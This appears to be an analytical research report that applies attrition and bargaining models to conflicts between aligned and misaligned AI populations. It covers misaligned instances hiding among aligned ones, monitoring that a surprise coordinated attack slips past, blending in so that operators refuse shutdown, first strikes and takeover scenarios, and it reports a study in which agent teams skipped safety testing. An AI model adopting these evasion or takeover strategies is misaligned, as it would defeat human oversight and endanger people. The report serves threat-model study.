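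But AI can make defenders faster too. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents helped detect the intruders almost instantly. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. Attackers had no statistically significant advantage when a defence counted as successful only if it kept the systems running. The contests did not include the old, slowly patched software that many real organisations use.

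Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard, as *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of 20 separate networks at the same moment has only a 12 per cent chance of disabling all 20. But it would still disable 18 on average, so this difficulty protects the defender only if the defender can recover or retaliate with what remains.

A surprise cyber attack usually needs flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model the search for them. If a system has V flaws, the attacker finds x of them and the defender finds and patches y, both at random, the attacker can expect to have

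x·(1 − y/V)

flaws left to use. With 100 flaws in the system, this comes to 9 if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 again if each finds 90. Better search tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

No new flaws appear in the model, but in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers but calls this "far from guaranteed". In the formal model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender can instead start with an advantage and lose it as its own investment in AI grows.

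### Reasons to strike first

A side may attack early because it expects to do badly as a defender. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* points out that any two opponents have two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose attacking B costs A three times what defending costs B, while attacking A costs B only a sixth of what defending costs A. A is at a disadvantage whether it attacks or defends, but the disadvantage is smaller if it attacks. B's advantage is also larger if B attacks, so both lean towards attacking. The essay suggests that this could push the opponents of a misaligned AI towards pre-emption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a related point about states, which may be quick to attack in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike is unjustified.

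Bystanders weaken the case for striking first. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers an agent that wants to survive and has found a hostile neighbour, but can't be sure it has found everyone else. In one example, the neighbour will attack at every later step, and striking first raises the agent's expected survival from 1.91 to 2.63 of three steps. An unseen third party could reverse this advantage by attacking whoever strikes or helping whoever holds back. If the agent assumes nothing about third parties, striking first is guaranteed to be better only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent. With 200 later steps, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

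These limits guard against the worst possible beliefs about third parties. An AI with good reason to think bystanders would stay out or help it could still expect to gain from striking first.

### One flaw in every copy

Copies of one model have the same weights, so an attack that disables one of them will probably work on the rest. Kearney and Martin's finding that luck matters little in large battles depends on losses being independent, so it doesn't hold here.

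Suppose A has 2,000 instances and B has 1,000 of equal quality, so A would win under both the square and linear laws. If all of A's instances run the same model, and B has a 20 per cent chance of finding an attack that disables that model before the fight, A has a 20 per cent chance of losing all 2,000. If each instance instead had a separate 20 per cent chance of failing, about 1,600 would remain and A would almost certainly win. The average loss is 400 instances in both cases. Adding copies of the same model wouldn't reduce A's risk of losing everything, because the attack would disable them too.

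A can counter this by running several different models. If it divides its 2,000 instances equally among five models with unrelated flaws, it keeps its majority as long as at least three of them survive, which has a 94 per cent chance. But using several models can lower A's chance of winning when its majority is narrow. With 1,200 instances, A would be outnumbered if it lost even one of the five models, because only 960 instances would remain. Its chance of winning falls to about a third, compared with 80 per cent if all its instances run one model.

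Models with different names may also share training data, software or hardware. If half of each model's 20 per cent risk comes from a flaw that all five share, A's chance of winning with 2,000 instances falls from 94 per cent to 89.

A side can also look for flaws in its own model before its opponent does. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. In the example with 100 flaws, an attacker that finds 50 can use about 25 of them if the defender has found a random 50, but none if the defender has found the same 50. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* also discusses writing software with a mathematical proof that it lacks whole categories of flaw, so the defender doesn't have to find each one.

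These defences may have to improve continually. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an arms race in which attackers' advantage in rare, system-wide failures compounds as both sides develop their AI.

### Misaligned instances among the aligned

A side can also be wrong about how many instances it has. If 500 of A's 2,000 apparent instances secretly work for B, which has 1,000 of its own, each side really has 1,500. Each hidden defector shifts the difference between the sides by two, as a captured unit does, because A loses one instance and B gains one. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyber attack had already compromised it.

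When misaligned instances look like aligned ones, Deitchman's ambush equations fit better than the square law, because only the hidden side can aim. Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, extend those equations to cover partial knowledge of where the enemy is. Let H be the number of hidden units, h their effectiveness, and o the effectiveness of an open unit that knows exactly where to aim. If p(H) is the chance that an open unit's attack is aimed at a hidden unit when H of them remain, the open side needs more than

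√( (2h/o) · ∫ u/p(u) du )

units to win, with the integral running from zero to the initial number of hidden units. If p is constant, the requirement is proportional to 1/√p, so a fourfold improvement in detection halves the number of units the open side needs.

For example, suppose 1,000 misaligned instances hide among 99,000 aligned ones, and both kinds are equally good at disabling a target they have identified. If the aligned side can recognise every misaligned instance, it needs just over 1,000 instances to win. If it must pick targets at random from all 100,000, it needs about 14,100, even if aligned instances that it stops by mistake restart at once. Its 99,000 instances are about 7 times that number, so its 99-to-1 majority gives it only about the same advantage as a 7-to-1 majority would if it could recognise every misaligned instance.

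Under the same equations, the misaligned side needs more than half of all instances to win if recognition is perfect, but only about 27 per cent if targeting is random. This assumes that misaligned instances can recognise each other, because otherwise they lose their advantage in aiming.

Mistakes also deprive the aligned side of useful work. In the population above, a detector that catches 90 per cent of misaligned instances and wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones would flag 900 misaligned and 4,950 aligned instances. Operators who depend on the flagged instances might refuse to shut them down. Kaplan and colleagues find a similar problem in counter-insurgency. If a government wants to avoid harming civilians, insurgents have a strong incentive to blend in with them, because this can prevent the government from attacking at all.

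They also find that insurgents whose positions are uncertain do best by spreading across several strongholds so as to maximize the number of soldiers needed to take them all. If the 1,000 misaligned instances spread equally over four networks of 100,000 each, the aligned side needs twice as many instances as before to clear all four at once. In the 2006 Lebanon war, which Kaplan and colleagues use as an example, Israel outnumbered Hezbollah almost ten to one but couldn't find most of its fighters.

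The main counter is better detection, which is easier when misbehaviour is repeated. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* notes that a person seeking a model's help with a weapon needs only one answer to defeat its refusals, but must go unnoticed on every request to defeat monitoring. An instance with a 1 per cent chance of being caught in each harmful act has only a 5 per cent chance of committing 300 of them undetected. Monitoring gives much less protection against instances that behave well until they all join a single surprise attack.

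### Teams that check less

So far this report has counted each instance as an independent fighter. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers all running the same model. They did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, completing a median of about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

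One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Programs written by teams caught a smaller share of cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for two others and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

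Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. On average, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task. The study tested only Claude models.

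Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements in advance.

These tests measured how agents weighed safety against cost, not how well they fought, so they don't give a value for a or b. But they do show that more instances can mean less checking. Suppose an instance working alone has a 10 per cent chance of noticing an intruder. If nine instances watch independently, the chance that at least one notices is 61 per cent. If each relies on the others to watch and its own chance falls to 1 per cent, the chance that any of the nine notices is 9 per cent, slightly lower than for one instance working alone.

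Poor teamwork of this kind would also lower the exponent on force size. If each doubling of a force cut every member's effectiveness by a quarter, the exponent under aimed fire would be about 1.58 instead of 2.

Misaligned instances might neglect shared work just as much, and either side could appoint leaders. Leaders would be more valuable targets, since losing one could make many other instances less useful. Using several kinds of model protects against shared flaws but might also make coordination harder. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, recommends variety partly for this reason, to stop AIs from uniting against people. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of 20 because its members can't coordinate a rush.

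### Bargaining instead of fighting

War destroys hardware that either side could have used, so both may prefer a deal. Goldstein applies a standard bargaining model to AIs and humans of roughly equal power. If side A has probability p of winning a war against side B, and the war would destroy a fraction d of all resources, A should accept any share above p·(1 − d) and B any share above (1 − p)·(1 − d). If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side does better with any share above 40 per cent than by fighting.

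The two sides may disagree about who would win. In the same example, no bargain satisfies both if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. Uncertainty about the numbers exponent could produce such a disagreement even if both sides counted every instance correctly. In the earlier two-to-one battle, both sides would expect to win if A thought the square law applied and B thought the linear law did.

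Goldstein expects serious disagreement between AIs and people because AI abilities are hard to measure, the two have never fought a war, and each side may bluff. He recommends war games and better tests of capability. Two AI populations might agree more easily, especially if they ran similar models and analysed evidence in similar ways.

Shifts in power can also prevent a peaceful settlement, even with perfect information. Suppose two sides divide equal resources in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period takes the resources of both periods. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only 20 per cent later. If war destroys a fifth of everything, fighting now gives A an expected 1.28 periods' worth of resources. Under peace, A can get at most all of the first period's resources, and B can then use its stronger position to limit A to 0.16 in the second, for a total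 of 1.16. A therefore attacks, although both sides would have been better off if B could have made a binding promise to give A more later.

AI could make such shifts large and sudden, because models improve with more computing power and help to build their successors. Some concessions would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an AI accepting an off-switch and being allowed to improve itself. Transferring chips would have the same problem, because the side that received them could demand more later. Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities, though each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

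If war begins, both sides may want to limit it but have no obvious place to stop. Human armies have used borders, rivers and the distinction between soldiers and civilians as limits. Goldstein notes that AIs may have no territory or civilians, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. He mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which might match each city with a cluster of computers that its attacker would lose in return. In a war between two AI populations, each side would at least have data centres that the other could spare, although perhaps only the aligned side would care about the people living nearby.

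A bargain also needs someone who can commit each side to it. Goldstein thinks AIs could make collective decisions through online votes and pooled money, but he also considers a guerrilla war fought by loosely coordinated AIs. In such a war, a deal with one group of misaligned instances wouldn't bind the others, and the aligned side might not know which group had broken it.

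## What a compute advantage is worth under each law

The bargain each side would accept depends on how it expects to do in a fight, and so partly on how much its compute would help. The simplest assumption is that both sides run models of the same size and use all their hardware for the conflict, so each side's number of instances is proportional to its share of the compute.

### Splits of 90 to 10 and 60 to 40

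Suppose A has 90 instances and B has 10 of equal quality. A wins with 80 instances left under the linear law, about 88 at an exponent of 1.5 and about 89 under the square law. Proportionally, the exponent affects A's losses more than its survivors, since A loses ten instances under the linear law and less than one under the square law.

B matches A when b/a, the effectiveness of B's instances relative to A's, equals (A/B)ⁿ. With a 90-to-10 compute split in A's favor, B's instances must be 9 times as effective as A's under the linear law, 27 times at n = 1.5 and 81 times under the square law. With a 60-to-40 split, they must be 1.5 times as effective under the linear law and 2.25 times under the square law.

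| Compute split | Effectiveness the minority needs at n = 1 | At n = 1.5 | At n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 75 to 25 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 90 to 10 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 99 to 1 | 99 | 985 | 9,801 |

The exponent therefore matters much more for a large lead than for a small one. By the same formula, a side whose instances are ten times as effective matches its opponent with 9 per cent of the combined compute under the linear law, 18 per cent at n = 1.5 and 24 per cent under the square law.

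An aligned majority may not be able to use all its compute in a conflict. Aligned systems would presumably spend most of their time working for people, while misaligned systems could devote all of theirs to the conflict. If the aligned side holds 90 per cent of the compute but can spare only a tenth of it, it has 9 instances in the conflict for every 10 on the misaligned side.

Under the square law, A can also lose much of its advantage by dividing its force. If B's ten instances fight A's 90 in nine successive groups of ten, B needs 9 times A's effectiveness instead of 81 times. The requirement is 9 times at any exponent, because B fights nine groups that are each the size of its original force.

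With a 60-to-40 split, a mistake such as dividing its forces can matter more to A than its lead. If A's 60 instances fight in three groups of 20, one group at a time, B's 40 equally effective instances win under the square law with 20 left. Under the linear law, A would still win. Capture also reduces the advantage of a lead, since it lowers the exponent by one. Under aimed fire, B would then need instances 9 times as effective, rather than 81 times, to match a 9-to-1 lead.

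### Many cheap instances or a few strong ones

Each side can also choose how large its instances are. Let C be a side's total compute and c the compute that each instance uses, so the side runs C/c instances. If effectiveness is proportional to c^g, the side's strength is proportional to

c^g · (C/c)ⁿ = Cⁿ · c^(g−n)

When g is less than n, a side is stronger with many small instances than with a few large ones. When g is greater than n, the opposite is true. Suppose g is 1, so an instance with ten times the compute is ten times as effective. Replacing 1,000 small instances with 100 large ones then cuts a side's strength to a tenth under the square law, leaves it unchanged under the linear law, and doubles it at n = 0.7.

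A side with less compute can't make up the shortage by choosing the right instance size if its opponent chooses equally well, because strength still scales with Cⁿ. B can win with 10 per cent of the compute only if A chooses badly. With n = 2 and g = ½, A would lose its advantage if each of its instances used more than about 19 times as much compute as each of B's.

Larger instances may also be harder to disable, and g should include this. If an instance with ten times the compute does ten times the damage and takes ten times as long to stop, g is 2, and instance size makes no difference even under the square law.

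The formula can't hold at every instance size. When g is below n, it implies that the smallest possible instances are best, but a model that can't find any weakness in the enemy's systems has zero effectiveness, however many copies are running. There may also be a limit to how many instances can coordinate.

### Evidence from board games

RAND's figures for aircraft, nine times the effectiveness for 4.7 times the price, imply a g of about 1.4. Nobody has measured g for AI systems that attack each other, but researchers have measured how compute affects skill at board games. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength and assumes that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. If a battle consists of duels and each loser drops out, this ratio is also the ratio of a to b, so playing strength is the same as effectiveness under the linear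 law.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained neural networks of different sizes on Connect Four and Pentago by having them play against themselves. Playing strength rose as network size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. The compute needed to evaluate a position is roughly proportional to network size, so g is also about 0.88. A network ten times as large as its opponent would win about 88 per cent of the time.

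In Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, g was slightly higher. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on boards of different sizes. Ten times as much training compute raised a program's Elo rating by about 500 points, which multiplied its strength by about 18. Without more training, a program could make the same gain by using about 15 times as much compute to search for moves during the game. These figures imply a g of about 1.06 for the compute used in play.

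Jones summarises the training result by saying that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The measured slope implies a win rate closer to 70 per cent. He compares the result to a toy model, suggested by Paul Christiano, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. In that model, one player drawing 100 numbers has the same chance of winning as a team of 100 drawing one each, so quantity and quality are interchangeable.

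With g this close to 1, instance size would matter little under the linear law. Making instances ten times larger would cut a side's strength by about 24 per cent if g is 0.88 and raise it by about 15 per cent if g is 1.06. Under the square law, the same change would make the side roughly 9 to 13 times weaker.

These values of g apply only while there is room to improve. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, larger neural networks stopped gaining strength as they approached perfect play. If attack and defence on computer networks have a similar ceiling, g would fall to zero near it, and extra compute would help only by running more instances.

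*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a lead in compute lasts can depend on how one measures performance. Even a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so running a chess program on a much bigger computer barely raises its chance of beating a human, but it can keep raising the program's strength relative to other programs. Relative strength is usually the better measure for a conflict between two AI populations, because both sides are improving.

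Language models may gain less from compute than game programs do. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If a task consists of many independent steps, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. Task length would then rise with training compute to the power 0.15. Even if the cost of running a model rose only with the square root of its training compute, task length would rise with running cost to the power of about 0.3.

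If effectiveness were proportional to the length of task a model can complete, instances of a smaller model would be better for any plausible exponent on numbers. But doubling that length might not double the damage the model does. It might add no damage, or it might let the model break into a valuable network for the first time. In that case, g would be very large around the size at which a model first succeeds and small elsewhere.

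### Chess with missing pieces

A stronger chess player can give a weaker one odds by starting without some pieces, which makes it possible to test skill against material. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing this way against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The blogger estimated their own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at about 3,549, which implies a chance of about one in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an even game.

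Each side in chess starts with 39 points of material by the usual piece values, not counting the king. When Stockfish started without its queen, which left it 30 points, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without both bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won nearly every game, and titotal needed about 50 attempts to beat it once.

titotal won mainly by exchanging pieces of equal value. If both sides lose 12 points, a lead of 39 to 30 becomes 27 to 18. The difference is still nine points, as it would be under the linear law with units of equal quality, but the ratio has risen from 1.3 to 1.5. The exchanges also remove pieces that Stockfish could have used to set traps.

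The results don't give a sensible value for the numbers exponent. In the games without two bishops, an 18 per cent material advantage offset a 1.3-million-fold difference in playing strength, which would require an exponent of about 84 in the state equation. An extra piece in chess is therefore very different from an extra unit in an attrition model, partly because a few pieces with distinct abilities can decide the game.

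Stockfish also plays as if its opponent were as good as it is, so it doesn't make the most of human mistakes. The Leela Chess Zero project's programs, built specifically for giving odds, do much better. According to the project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human playing fast games against the version that starts without a queen needs to be close to international master level to break even, which is far above titotal's level.

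Humans in the Jerusalem tournament had up to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played quickly. Starting without a rook, the program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even at this speed. In games of a few minutes, the program won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against some of the world's top 50 players.

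Time also mattered when the program gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. Kaufman offered a prize to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, managed it, by 20 points to 14. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second per move helped the humans considerably. In a conflict with AI systems, a side with more resources might similarly lose because it can't use them quickly enough.

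Records of public games probably exaggerate the program's ability. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning consistently either stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. People may also copy the program's fast pace and play worse than usual.

The number of Elo points a knight is worth varies with the level of play, but it would be constant if skill and material combined as they do in the state equation. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts the value at around 1,000 points for international masters and perhaps 50 for eight-year-olds. Hintze, in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, had Stockfish play itself with 20 search depths and 21 combinations of missing pieces. The value of a piece varied there too, but it tended to be lower for deeper searches.

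This may be because deeper searches led to more draws, and Hintze also had to extrapolate many of the ratings. But neither pattern fits a constant exchange rate between skill and material. In chess, a player with enough extra material can defeat a much better one, but these results don't show how much would be enough elsewhere.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that if aligned systems start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they can keep about 99 per cent of long-run influence. The name comes from an argument about symmetrical games such as Hex. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

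Some models preserve the two sides' compute shares, unlike a fight to the finish. If instances capture each other through pairwise contact and both sides are equally skilled, the captures cancel out, whatever the size of each side. With an exponent of 1, shares also stay constant if both sides spend their income on chips and earn the same amount per chip, because each buys new chips in proportion to its existing share. A winner-take-all lottery preserves shares on average if each side's chance of winning equals its compute share.

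If the exponent n is above 1 and the two sides are equally skilled, Christiano's assumption underestimates an aligned majority's chance of winning. For example, if the odds in the lottery depend on the squares of the two sides' compute, a side with 60 per cent of the compute has a 69 per cent chance of winning, and a side with 99 per cent has a 99.99 per cent chance.

Critics doubt that the two sides have the same options. A misaligned AI could release a disease that kills people without harming computers, and the aligned side would have no equivalent attack. It could also hide until it was ready to strike, which the aligned majority can't do because the plan only works for a side that nobody is looking for.

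These objections concern a and b, or the size of the first blow, but not the exponent. An AI with 1 per cent of the instances, each as effective as its opponent's, would have to disable about 99 per cent of its opponent's instances by surprise to be evenly matched under any of the laws. If it disabled only 90 per cent, its instances would need to be 9.9 times as effective as the survivors under the linear law, or 98 times under the square law.

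A smaller handicap can decide the outcome when compute is split more evenly. Suppose human oversight halves the effectiveness of aligned instances. An aligned side with 99 per cent of the compute would still win easily. With 60 per cent, it would lose under the linear law but win narrowly under the square law.

Fogelson and colleagues also ask whether protection adds up across aligned systems. If it does, a larger aligned population is safer, as attrition models imply. But if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe despite all the aligned ones, even a 99 per cent share might not prevent it.

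### Theft and attack times

An informal game from the online debate about AI conflict compares quantity with quality. One player runs N simple AIs, each with a chance p of stealing one coin per turn. The other runs one advanced AI with a chance q of stealing V coins per turn. On average, the simple AIs steal N·p coins per turn and the advanced one steals q·V. For example, 100 simple AIs that each succeed 10 per cent of the time steal as much as one advanced AI that takes 20 coins half the time.

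This is aimed fire with capture, so a side's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. Which side does better depends on the values chosen, and a fair comparison of the two strategies would need the cost of running each AI, which the game leaves out. The advanced AI's results also vary more. In the example, it takes either 20 coins or none each turn, while the simple AIs usually take between 7 and 13. A player who is behind might therefore prefer the advanced AI, because a lucky turn could put them ahead.

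Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft, "The Polarity Problem", implies an exponent only with an added assumption about how compute affects attack and defence times. Suppose both times are inversely proportional to compute, and two AIs, A and B, appear at the same moment, with A having nine times as much compute as B. A's attack succeeds if it requires at most nine times as much work as B's defence, so the compute ratio counts to the first power, as it does under the linear law. If times fell only with the square root of compute, A's attack would succeed only if it required at most three times as much work.

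Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an attacker that has to divide its resources among several rivals and defeat all of them. If B's compute belonged to ten separate AIs of equal size, A could still use nine times as much compute as its target in each attack. But A could be likely to win each attack and still be unlikely to defeat all ten, as with simultaneous attacks on many networks. A large compute share is therefore worth less to a side that needs total control than to one that only needs to survive.

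### Deficits that intelligence can't overcome

Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. Even a poor chess player could beat a superintelligence that started with only a king and pawns. Hoel expects that in the strategy game *StarCraft*, a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently. He concludes that a lone AI couldn't conquer the world, even if it were 100 times smarter than people at everything they do.

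As long as the numbers exponent n is above zero, a large enough advantage in numbers can overcome the AI's advantage in intelligence. Suppose that being 100 times smarter made each of the AI's units 100 times as effective. To win, people would need more than 10 times as many units as the AI under the square law (n = 2), 100 times as many under the linear law (n = 1) and 10,000 times as many at n = 0.5. At a low exponent, the required advantage may be larger than anyone could achieve.

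titotal reaches a similar conclusion in reply to Robert Miles, who compares people fighting a superior AI to a chess amateur playing a grandmaster. Read as a claim about any ratio of forces, Miles's comparison would need an exponent of zero. It could also hold at a higher exponent if the AI's advantage in quality were large enough. titotal adds that less capable AIs that people can control might defeat a more capable one if they had enough resources.

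Hoel and titotal disagree about whether chess understates or overstates the value of intelligence. Hoel thinks intelligence often matters less in more complicated games, because chaotic events are hard to predict and resources count for more. titotal thinks that in the real world, secrets, new technology and betrayal would give the more intelligent side extra opportunities. In an attrition model, they disagree about how much intelligence raises effectiveness, and they could still disagree about this even if both accepted the same exponent.

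Hoel's conclusion also depends on the AI remaining alone. A single instance fighting the whole world has too large a deficit to win under either law, but an AI that can copy itself onto rented or captured chips may not have to fight until that deficit is much smaller.
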